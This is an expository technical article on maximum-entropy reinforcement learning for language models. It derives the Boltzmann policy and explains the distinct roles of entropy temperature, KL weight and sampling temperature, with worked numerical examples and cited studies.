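# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning for aligning language models, and the temperature parameter

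## The maximum-entropy objective and the meanings of temperature

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making system to earn reward while keeping its choices as random as the reward allows. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward alone, so its ideal policy can always choose the same best action. The maximum-entropy version adds a bonus for randomness, and a coefficient called the temperature sets how much reward each unit of randomness is worth. Early work applied the idea to taxi routes and simulated helicopters. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models uses the same mathematics, often in altered form and under other names.

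A language model receives a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token. The model is therefore a policy, π(y | x), which gives every possible response a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the response, usually once it is complete. Training adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

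In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's preferences. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to many such choices. They usually model the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two responses, so only differences in reward matter. The developers then train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is right.

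Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y | x) log π(y | x)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that splits its probability evenly over four responses has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39 nats, and one that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero. Taricco (2026) lists the entropy of the next token and the diversity of complete responses as separate quantities in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and warns against treating such measures as interchangeable. The H in the formula above is the entropy over complete responses. It equals the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the policy.

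### The least committed explanation of behaviour

The entropy bonus originated in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do by finding a reward function that would explain their demonstrations of a task. A common approach describes each trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) by a list of features, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, and looks for a policy whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. If the totals match, the policy and the demonstrator earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are.

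Unfortunately the match settles very little. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and that many different policies produce the same feature totals. They broke the tie with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had set out in 1957: among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, choose the one with the highest entropy. Any other choice would express a preference for some trajectories that the data do not support. The resulting distribution over trajectories ζ has a simple form when actions have certain outcomes,

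P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) is the list of feature totals, θ the list of reward weights, and Z(θ) the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal reward get equal probability, and higher reward makes a trajectory exponentially more likely.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy model on data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, tracked for twelve weeks over more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the city as a network of more than 300,000 road segments. After the model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips, its most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.74% for the best competing method and 72.38% for a planner that chose the fastest route. The model's advantage was larger in the probability it assigned to the drivers' routes. Their average log probability was −6.85, against −7.91 for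 a model that chose road by road, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model.

### Causal entropy

The 2008 model handled random outcomes only through an approximation. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, his doctoral thesis, gave a version for settings where information arrives over time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, set out the core of it. Ordinary conditional entropy measures the uncertainty about each action given the whole sequence of states, including states that come later. Causal entropy conditions each action A_t only on the states S and actions up to that moment:

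H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1…S_t, A_1…A_(t−1))

The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's own transitions, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Maximising the total therefore gives an agent credit for entering states where the environment's transitions are highly random. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this unwanted contribution from the environment "bonus entropy".

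Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with a choice between two routes. The long route always reaches a goal worth 1. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100, so its true average value is −49.5. The causal version uses this average. The trajectory-level calculation instead uses the logarithm of the average of exp(value), a formula given by Levine (2018) in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. For the shortcut, this is log(½·e¹ + ½·e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 0.31, because the −100 outcome adds almost nothing to the sum. A penalty of 0.7 on the long route would be enough to make this calculation favour the shortcut.

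Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that their distribution minimises the worst-case log loss over all behaviour consistent with the matched features. In a simulated test, they generated five deliberately noisy helicopter flights of 100 steps each and learned a cost function from them. Under the true cost function, the resulting controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. A rival method did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

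The two versions are equivalent for a single response from a language model, because each chosen token is added to the end of the text with certainty and the environment contributes no entropy. Gleave and Toyer show this equivalence for all such deterministic problems. The versions differ once the text includes a user's replies or a tool's output, which the policy does not control.

### From finding the reward to finding the policy

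The inverse problem contains the forward one. To maximise entropy subject to matching the demonstrator's features φ, Gleave and Toyer attach a Lagrange multiplier θ to each matching condition. (A Lagrange multiplier is a price on violating a constraint, and at the right price the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one.) The combined expression is

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(E_π[φ] − E_D[φ]),

where E_π is the average under the policy and E_D the average in the demonstrations. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best policy for the current θ, and then moves θ in the direction that closes the gap between the two feature averages.

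During the first step θ is fixed, and so is E_D[φ]. What remains to maximise is E_π[θ·φ] + H(π). Since θ·φ is a weighted sum of features, it is a reward function, and the prices on the constraints have become its weights. Anyone who already has a reward from elsewhere can drop the second step and keep the first:

J(π) = E[r] + α·H(π)

In the inverse problem, the data determine the balance between reward and randomness, because an erratic demonstrator yields small weights θ and a consistent one yields large weights. The forward problem has no demonstrator, so somebody has to set the balance by choosing a new coefficient, α. The justification for maximizing entropy also changes, because Jaynes's principle is advice to an observer about how to describe what they do not know, while the forward objective rewards the policy itself for being random. Taricco gives the usual reasons for rewarding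 randomness, which are that it encourages exploration and smooths policy improvement, but these do not imply a particular value of α, and Taricco adds that entropy "is not universally beneficial".

### Deriving the Boltzmann policy

The forward objective has an exact solution when the policy can be any distribution at all. Fix a prompt and a maximum length, so that the number of possible responses is finite, and write π(y) and r(y) for short. The task is to maximise

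J = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − α Σ_y π(y) log π(y)

subject to Σ_y π(y) = 1. Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint:

L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − α Σ_y π(y) log π(y) + λ(1 − Σ_y π(y))

Differentiate with respect to the probability of one response. The derivative of π log π is log π + 1, so at the maximum

r(y) − α(log π(y) + 1) − λ = 0.

Solve for the logarithm, then exponentiate:

log π(y) = r(y)/α − 1 − λ/α

π(y) = exp(r(y)/α) · exp(−1 − λ/α)

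The second factor is the same for every response. The probabilities must add to one, so it equals 1/Z with Z = Σ_y exp(r(y)/α), and the optimum is

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z.

This is the Boltzmann policy. Exponentials are never negative, so its probabilities are non-negative without a separate constraint. Entropy is strictly concave and expected reward is linear, so this policy is the only maximum for any α above zero.

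Substituting r(y) = α log π*(y) + α log Z back into the objective gives a second useful form, valid for any policy:

J(π) = α log Z − α·KL(π‖π*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π − log π* over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Maximising the objective therefore means moving the policy as close as possible to the Boltzmann policy π*. A network that cannot represent π* exactly can at best reach the distribution closest to it in KL divergence among those it can represent.

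The ratio of two responses' probabilities is exp((r₁ − r₂)/α). Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this ratio, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. Levine notes that the temperature adds no generality, since the reward can always be multiplied by 1/α instead. Readers therefore can't interpret the value of α in a training recipe without knowing the scale of the reward.

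For three possible responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these policies:

| α | Probability of reward 2 | Probability of reward 1 | Probability of reward 0 | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 2.00 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 1.07 | 1.095 |

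As α falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, or divides evenly among those that tie for it, and the objective reduces to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. As α grows without limit, the rewards stop affecting the policy, which becomes uniform, with entropy log 3 ≈ 1.099 in this example. A uniform policy over text would give equal probability to every string that the vocabulary allows, and almost all of those strings are noise.

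A language model chooses tokens, so the distribution over responses has to come apart into one distribution per step. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the recursion, which with a temperature and deterministic text reads

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. V is the "soft" value of a partial response, and Q is the soft value of adding a particular token. Replacing the log-sum-exp with a plain maximum gives value iteration, the classical method for finding a policy that maximises only reward. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response cancels the intermediate V terms and leaves exp(r(y)/α)/Z, so the step-by-step policy and the whole-response policy are the same.

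The soft value V depends on how many good continuations there are, as well as how good they are. Ziebart and colleagues showed the effect of this in the 2008 paper with three equally good paths, two of which share a first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that scores each first step by its single best continuation would score the two first steps equally, giving the unshared path 50% and the other two 25% each. With the soft value, having two good paths after the shared step raises that step's V by α log 2 and its probability to two thirds.

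### Control as probabilistic inference

Levine derives the same objective from probability theory by attaching to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", whose probability of "yes" is exp(r/α). (This is a valid probability only if rewards are at most zero, which subtracting the largest reward guarantees.) Suppose every variable is "yes". If all actions were equally likely beforehand and outcomes are certain, Bayes' rule gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(total reward/α), which is the Boltzmann policy again. Finding a policy then amounts to approximating this posterior distribution, and minimising the KL divergence to it is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus α times entropy. If outcomes are random, conditioning on "yes" also changes the environment's probabilities, so the agent acts as if it could control chance and takes the reckless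 shortcuts described earlier. Levine prevents this by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and varying only the policy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) re-examines the framework for agents that must learn about an unknown system, and presents an existing algorithm, K-learning, as a modification suited to that statistical problem. The starting distribution over actions also need not be uniform. For a language model, the natural choice is the model before reinforcement learning.

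### Three quantities with one name

The name "temperature" comes from physics. A physical system in contact with a heat bath occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the bath's temperature and k is a constant. The hotter the bath, the more the probability spreads beyond the lowest-energy states. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, review how this distribution follows from maximising entropy with the average energy held fixed. Replacing energy with negative reward and kT with α gives the Boltzmann policy, so α is a temperature in the strict mathematical sense. It is part of the training objective and affects the network's weights.

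The second quantity is the weight β on agreement with a reference model π_ref, the frozen copy that serves in RLHF as an anchor. A single objective covers the cases:

J = E[r] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref]

The last term is high when the policy writes what the reference model would find probable. The usual KL penalty is the special case α = β, because KL(π‖π_ref) = −E[log π_ref] − H(π): the penalty is a cross-entropy cost minus an entropy, both with the same weight. Pure maximum entropy is the case β = 0. To solve the general problem, put r + β log π_ref in place of r in the derivation above, which gives

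π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

With α = β this becomes π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Here β divides the reward in the exponent, so it can also be called a temperature, but only because the KL divergence contains an entropy term. When α and β differ, only α divides the reward, and β controls how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model.

The symbol β can mislead because it has two meanings. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) follows the physics convention, in which β is inverse temperature. There, β = 1/α scales the reward, so a large β makes the policy favor reward strongly, whereas a large β used as a KL weight keeps the policy close to the reference model.

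The sampling temperature T, the third, has no part in the training objective. It acts when the model draws a token. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of drawing it is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

This is Boltzmann's formula again, with logits in place of rewards and single tokens in place of states. At T = 1, the model samples from the distribution its network computes. Lowering T sharpens that distribution and raising T flattens it, without changing the weights.

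| Quantity | Where it acts | As it approaches zero | As it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, with β = 0 | Training objective | The highest-reward response | Every string equally likely |
| β, with α = β | Training objective | The highest-reward response that the reference model can produce | The reference model |
| T | Drawing each token | The most probable next token, at every step | Every token equally likely, at every step |

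For a response of one token, α and T are interchangeable. A policy trained to the Boltzmann optimum has logits r/α plus a constant, so dividing them by T gives the optimum for a temperature of α·T. This isn't true of longer responses, because T acts on each token separately and α on the response as a whole. In the example of the three equally good paths, two share a first step. The optimal policy gives each path a probability of one third at any α, so lowering α in training would leave them equally likely. Sampling that policy at T = 0.5 instead squares the odds of the shared first step, from 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, and the paths end up with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

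## Writing the objective for text, with or without a reference model

Developers who apply the objective to a language model make two choices before training. The first is the unit of action, which can be a whole response or a single token. This choice mostly changes how the objective is written out. The second is the base distribution, which the optimal policy matches when every response earns the same reward, and this choice changes what the optimal policy writes. The base distribution is uniform over strings in pure maximum entropy, and it is the reference model under the usual KL penalty.

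### Responses and tokens as actions

In the whole-response form, the policy receives a prompt x, takes a single action y and earns a single reward. With the entropy written out as an average of −log π, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − α log π(y | x)].

The token form breaks the response into steps, with s_t for the text so far and a_t for the next token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning, which stops at an end-of-text token. The objective becomes

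J(π) = E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) + α H_t)],

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at s_t. A reward model normally scores only finished text, so r(s_t, a_t) is zero until the last token, while the reference term contributes at every token. Rafailov and colleagues point out an oddity here: developers fit the reward model as if a response were one action, and then optimise the policy token by token.

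The two forms give every policy the same score. The reference terms match because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The entropies match for the same reason, plus one averaging step. By the chain rule of probability,

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t),

and taking the negative average of both sides gives

H(π) = −E[Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)] = E[Σ_t H_t].

The last equality holds because, among responses that share the prefix s_t, the average of −log π(a_t | s_t) is H_t. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) includes a proof for a fixed-length formulation. The identity also holds for responses of varying length if the end-of-text token is included, since the decision to stop contributes entropy too.

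The average has to be over prefixes sampled from the policy itself. Suppose a policy begins with A or B, each with probability one half. After A the rest of the response is certain, and after B there are four equally likely continuations. The response entropy is log 2 + ½ log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Measuring the same policy's token entropies on a dataset of responses that all begin with B would give log 2 + log 4, or about 2.08 nats.

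Published entropy curves usually plot a different quantity, the average entropy per token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), for example, defines policy entropy as the token entropy averaged over the length of each response. For 1,000-token responses, an average of 0.3 nats per token means roughly 300 nats of entropy per response. If the code averages the entropy over L tokens but doesn't divide the reward by L, a weight of c on the average corresponds to α = c/L in the objective above. If the code also divides the reward by L, the factor cancels.

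### Credit for later entropy

A token affects the entropy of a response in two ways. It has its own distribution, and it also determines which distributions come next. The gradient in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) includes both effects:

∇H(π) = −E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · Σ_(k≥t) log π(a_k | s_k)]

The inner sum covers the current token and all later ones. A common shortcut is to add the token entropies to the loss as a separate term and differentiate each one with its prefix held fixed, which keeps only the k = t term. In the example with A and B, the shortcut's gradient is zero at an even split. The full gradient raises the probability of B to four fifths, where all five responses are equally likely and the entropy is log 5, about 1.61 nats.

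In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recover the full gradient by adding −α log π(a_t | s_t) to the reward at every step, a form of reward shaping. They compared this with the shortcut inside PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm most classical RLHF work uses) on three simulated robots, with five random seeds each. Average scores with the full gradient were higher on two robots (4,994 against 3,291, and 3,105 against 2,696) and level on the third. The size of the gain is uncertain because scores varied widely between seeds and the two versions used different coefficients. A third variant, which counted each step's own entropy twice, scored −115 on the first robot with the same coefficient as the full version. Copying an entropy coefficient between implementations is therefore unsafe without checking how the code applies it.

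A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), argues that "the unit of entropy regularization should be the token, not the sequence." It calls a uniform bonus inefficient because entropy concentrates at a few positions, such as planning and transitional words. This is consistent with the chain rule, under which equal weights on all tokens reproduce the response entropy exactly. Unequal weights define a different objective with a different optimum, so they have to be justified by how well they work.

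### Soft values with a reference model

The soft value recursion needs only one new term to accommodate a reference model:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

The formulas for V and the token probabilities stay the same, and V is zero once the text has ended. If a tool returns random output between two tokens, the formulas use the average of V(s′) over the possible outputs.

With the usual KL penalty (α = β), V has a direct interpretation, which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives for text generation with a reward at the end:

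V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | s]

Let the reference model finish the partial response many times, exponentiate each reward divided by β, average the results, and take the logarithm. (Zhang uses as reference the checkpoint that generated the training data, but the algebra works for any reference that gives every response positive probability.)

Using the plain average reward of those completions instead generally leads to a different policy, although sampled rewards estimate that average directly. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with A or B. After A, half of its completions earn 1 and half earn 0, and after B they all earn 0.5. The average rewards are equal, so a token-level update based on them leaves A and B equally likely. At β = 0.1, the soft value is about 0.93 after A and 0.5 after B, and the optimal policy starts with A about 74 times as often as with B, because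 after A it can choose the completions that earn 1. Zhang deliberately uses the average-reward update, as a step from the current policy, partly because computing the soft version requires the soft value of every prefix.

### Logits as a soft Q-function

A language model turns logits into probabilities with a softmax, and the optimal policy is a softmax of Q/α. Rafailov and colleagues take the resemblance literally. Write z(s, a) for the logits of any language model sampled at T = 1, and define Q(s, a) = α·z(s, a). The soft value V(s) is then α times the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and the model's own token probabilities equal exp((Q − V)/α), as the optimal policy requires. What remains is to find a reward that makes the equation for Q hold as well, and rearranging it gives one:

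r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(s′)

Everything on the right can be computed from the two models, so the model is the exact optimum for this reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, there is a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

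The theorem shows that the network already has the right form to store a soft Q-function, so a training method can fit one without adding a second network. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this kind of identity. The theorem doesn't show that training gave the model any particular aim, because it applies equally to a network with random weights, which is optimal for some reward that nobody would want. The implied reward also "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

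The logits also contain less information than a Q-function normally would. Adding the same constant c(s) to every logit at a given prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises V(s) by α·c(s) and so moves reward between neighbouring tokens. Summed over a response, these changes cancel except for α·c at the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Complete responses to the same prompt can therefore still be compared, but the reward attributed to an individual token depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

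### The two parts of the KL penalty

Since −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref], a KL penalty of weight β already includes an entropy bonus of weight β and a reward of the same weight for text that is probable under the reference model. These two terms cancel at the start of training, when the policy is the reference model.

When the two parts have different weights, the optimum is the general one from the previous section, proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r/α). For α = β, Tan and Hong (2025) describe this optimum as an energy-based model in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, with the reward as negative energy and the reference model as the base measure. They stress that the form follows from the objective, not from the algorithm that optimises it.

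If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the KL optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged. For example, if the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.25 is right 86% of the time. Pure maximum entropy would instead make all correct strings equally likely. If the checker looks only at the final answer, those include every string in which gibberish precedes the right number.

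When rewards are equal, the policy sharpens the reference distribution if the exponent β/α is above 1 and flattens it if the exponent is below 1. As α goes to zero with β fixed, the policy becomes deterministic and always produces the response with the highest r + β log π_ref. A cross-entropy penalty alone can therefore keep a policy's text plausible without preserving its variety.

Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty puts the exponent below 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two language models this way, one to insert errors into correct mathematical steps and the other to detect them. Each model's objective has a KL penalty of weight τ and an entropy bonus of weight c_H, so α = τ + c_H, β = τ and the exponent is τ/(τ + c_H).

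Flattening can make wrong tokens much more likely when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and at some position the reference model gives the right token a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest evenly among the others. With an exponent of 0.9, the combined probability of the wrong tokens rises from 0.01% to 0.07%. If all 1,000 positions of a response were like this, the chance of writing it without a wrong token would fall from 90% to 48%. With an exponent of 0.5, the right token would have a probability of only 31% at each position. Real distributions are less regular, but they have the same long tail of tokens with negligible individual probabilities, and flattening raises all of those probabilities at once.

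Wang and colleagues tried an exponent above 1 when retraining robots to satisfy an extra requirement without losing the original skill. They set the weight on the original policy to between about 1.3 and 100 times the entropy weight. The combined score was higher than with a standard KL penalty for all three robots, rising from 5,419 to 5,489, from 3,864 to 4,401 and from 4,019 to 5,568. On the second robot, though, both methods did worse than the original policy, which scored 5,134 without retraining. Equal weights are evidently not always best, but the experiment doesn't show which ratio to use for text.

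### Counting the possible responses

The choice of base distribution matters far more for text than for most control problems because there are so many possible strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^50, or about e^541, possible responses of 50 tokens. Suppose one of them earns a reward of 10 and all the others earn 0.

Under pure maximum entropy, the good response has weight exp(10/α) and the rest have a combined weight of about e^541. The good response gets half the probability when these weights are equal, at α = 10/541, or about 0.018. At much higher temperatures, the optimal policy produces noise, because a uniform policy gets an entropy bonus of 541α, which exceeds the reward of 10.

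If we add a reference model that gives the good response a probability of e^−40, and use the KL penalty with α = β, the good response has weight e^−40·exp(10/β) and the others together have a weight of almost exactly 1. The good response gets half the probability at β = 10/40 = 0.25. In general, this happens when the reward divided by the temperature equals the response's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) under the base distribution. The surprisal is 10.8 nats per token under the uniform base and an average of 0.8 under this reference model.

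| | Uniform base | Reference model as base |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the good response | 541 nats | 40 nats |
| Weight at which it gets half the probability | α ≈ 0.018 | β = 0.25 |
| Its probability if the weight is 8% higher | about e^−40 | about 5% |
| Preference for a reward of 10 over 9.9, all else equal | about 220 to 1 | about 1.5 to 1 |

The lower rows show the more serious problem with the uniform base. Its temperature has to be so low that a reward difference of 0.1 becomes a preference of 220 to 1. This leaves little variety among good responses of slightly different quality, which the entropy bonus was meant to provide. Slightly above the critical temperature, the probability of the good response falls to almost zero. The critical temperature also depends on response length, and would be about 0.009 for a response of 100 tokens.

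Real prompts have many acceptable answers, but this raises the critical α only slightly. If e^100 different responses all earned a reward of 10, the critical α would rise to 10/441, or about 0.023.

These are properties of the optimum, and a short run that starts from a competent model may stop long before reaching it. The pull toward it is still visible in practice. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model's outputs before and after training with a strong entropy bonus. The model at first wrote coherent solution steps, with entropy that was low on average and varied between positions. After training, it wrote largely meaningless sequences, with high entropy at nearly every token. The paper tentatively attributes this to a chain reaction in which one uncertain token makes the next more uncertain, a risk that grows with the length of the sequence.

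With a uniform base, only the reward distinguishes language from noise. Reward models and answer checkers don't make that distinction, but the reference model can, and Wang and colleagues show how to treat it as a reward. Suppose human text follows a Boltzmann distribution for some unknown reward r_human at temperature β, and the reference model has learned that distribution. Then β log π_ref equals r_human minus a constant for each prompt, and, up to that constant, the KL-penalised objective is the pure maximum-entropy objective for r_human + r. This is a strong assumption, and Wang and colleagues attribute the plain KL penalty's weak results on one of their robots to the failure of similar assumptions.

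### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give another reason for the penalty. With reward alone (α = β = 0), the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a flawed reward. It would happen even if the learner had tried every string and the reward were perfect, because one response would still score highest.

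That may not be a fault in every task, since a person who wants a document translated may need only the best translation. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for this view, but argue that a full distribution is useful even then. It gives a measure of the model's uncertainty, and decoding methods that use the whole distribution often improve on its single most probable output, which is frequently poor. The argument for variety still applies to such tasks, though less strongly than to open-ended writing.

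Their alternative uses Levine's construction with the reference model as the prior over responses, instead of treating all actions as equally likely. The evidence is again the imaginary observation that the response is optimal, and the posterior is exactly the KL-penalised optimum, π*. J(π)/β is then a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence, with a gap of KL(π‖π*), so raising J moves the policy towards the posterior. This procedure is called variational inference. By the same argument, pure maximum entropy is Bayesian inference with a prior that assigns every string the same probability, which is a poor description of what we know about text.

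The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can define the target as the reference model with all swearing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled to sum to one. The developer can then train a model to approximate that target, or sample from it exactly by redrawing from the reference model until a response contains no swear words. If the chatbot misbehaves, the developer can check separately whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

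Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term, and that methods that minimise a different divergence, and so are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, obtain comparable results. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of a strictly broader family of methods that match a target distribution. This is a good argument for regarding the penalty as part of the goal and not as a safety device added afterwards. Under either description, a given KL-penalised run optimises the same J, with the same optimum.

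Bayes' rule also doesn't determine the temperature, β. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which has the same effect as observing the evidence twice, and the rule doesn't specify how many times to count a reward model's score. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before a run, which include β.

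## Setting a fixed temperature

The simplest way to set α or β is to choose a value before training and keep it fixed for the whole run. The three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0 show what each choice costs:

| α | Probabilities of rewards 2, 1 and 0 | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.32 | 1.02 |

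Raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers expected reward by 0.28 units and raises entropy by 0.39 nats, a loss of about 0.70 units of reward per nat gained. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers reward by almost as much but adds only 0.19 nats, a loss of about 1.36 units per nat. The uniform policy has an entropy of 1.10 nats and an expected reward of 1, so gaining the last 0.08 nats would lower reward by about 4 units per nat.

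In both steps of the table, the price lies between the two temperatures. To see why this always happens, suppose that the best policy at α₁ has expected reward R₁ and entropy H₁, and the best policy at a higher temperature α₂ has R₂ and H₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other on its own objective:

R₁ + α₁H₁ ≥ R₂ + α₁H₂

R₂ + α₂H₂ ≥ R₁ + α₂H₁

Rearranging gives

α₁(H₂ − H₁) ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ α₂(H₂ − H₁).

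The temperature is therefore the most reward that the developer will give up for one more nat of entropy. The proof doesn't use the Boltzmann formula, so the result also holds for networks that can't represent the exact optimum, as long as each run finds the best policy its network can represent. With a KL penalty, the same argument shows that the reward lost for each nat by which the divergence falls lies between the two values of β.

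### The scale of the reward

The link between reward scale and temperature doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula either. Multiply every reward by a positive constant c, and the objective becomes

E[c·r] + α·H(π) = c·(E[r] + (α/c)·H(π)).

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't change which policy scores highest, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing α by c. If the objective includes a reference model, β becomes β/c as well. But the gradients become c times larger, which changes the size of the training steps unless the optimiser rescales them.

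Reward models differ in scale. Developers usually fit them with the same formula, under which a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the better response with odds of e to 1, or about 73% of the time. But a model fitted to more consistent judgements will assign larger gaps to the same pairs of responses. Suppose one reward model separates a good response from a mediocre one by 0.5 and another separates them by 5. If both responses are equally likely under the reference model, the KL-penalised optimal policy at β = 0.25 produces the good one about 7 times as often as the mediocre one under the first reward model, and nearly 500 million times as often under the second. Matching the first ratio with the second reward model would take β = 2.5. Developers therefore need to rescale β when they switch to a reward model with a different scale.

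### When the optimum is a single answer

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a model's outputs varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that in common settings the objective itself asks for nearly a single answer, so better optimisation would not help. Their main tool is the ratio of two responses' probabilities at the optimum, in which the normalising constant cancels:

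log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, only the reward gap matters. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus without a reference model exaggerates small reward gaps in the same way.

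If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In one simulation, a 15-to-1 preference between two equally correct answers was still 15 to 1 after training. Lowering β therefore can't help a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives catch up with one it gives often.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The two responses are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. Their probabilities are within a factor of two only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21, and at β = 0.01 the higher-reward response is about ten billion times as likely as the other. A realistic prompt has many good responses with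 different rewards and reference probabilities, and generally no single β makes them all equally likely.

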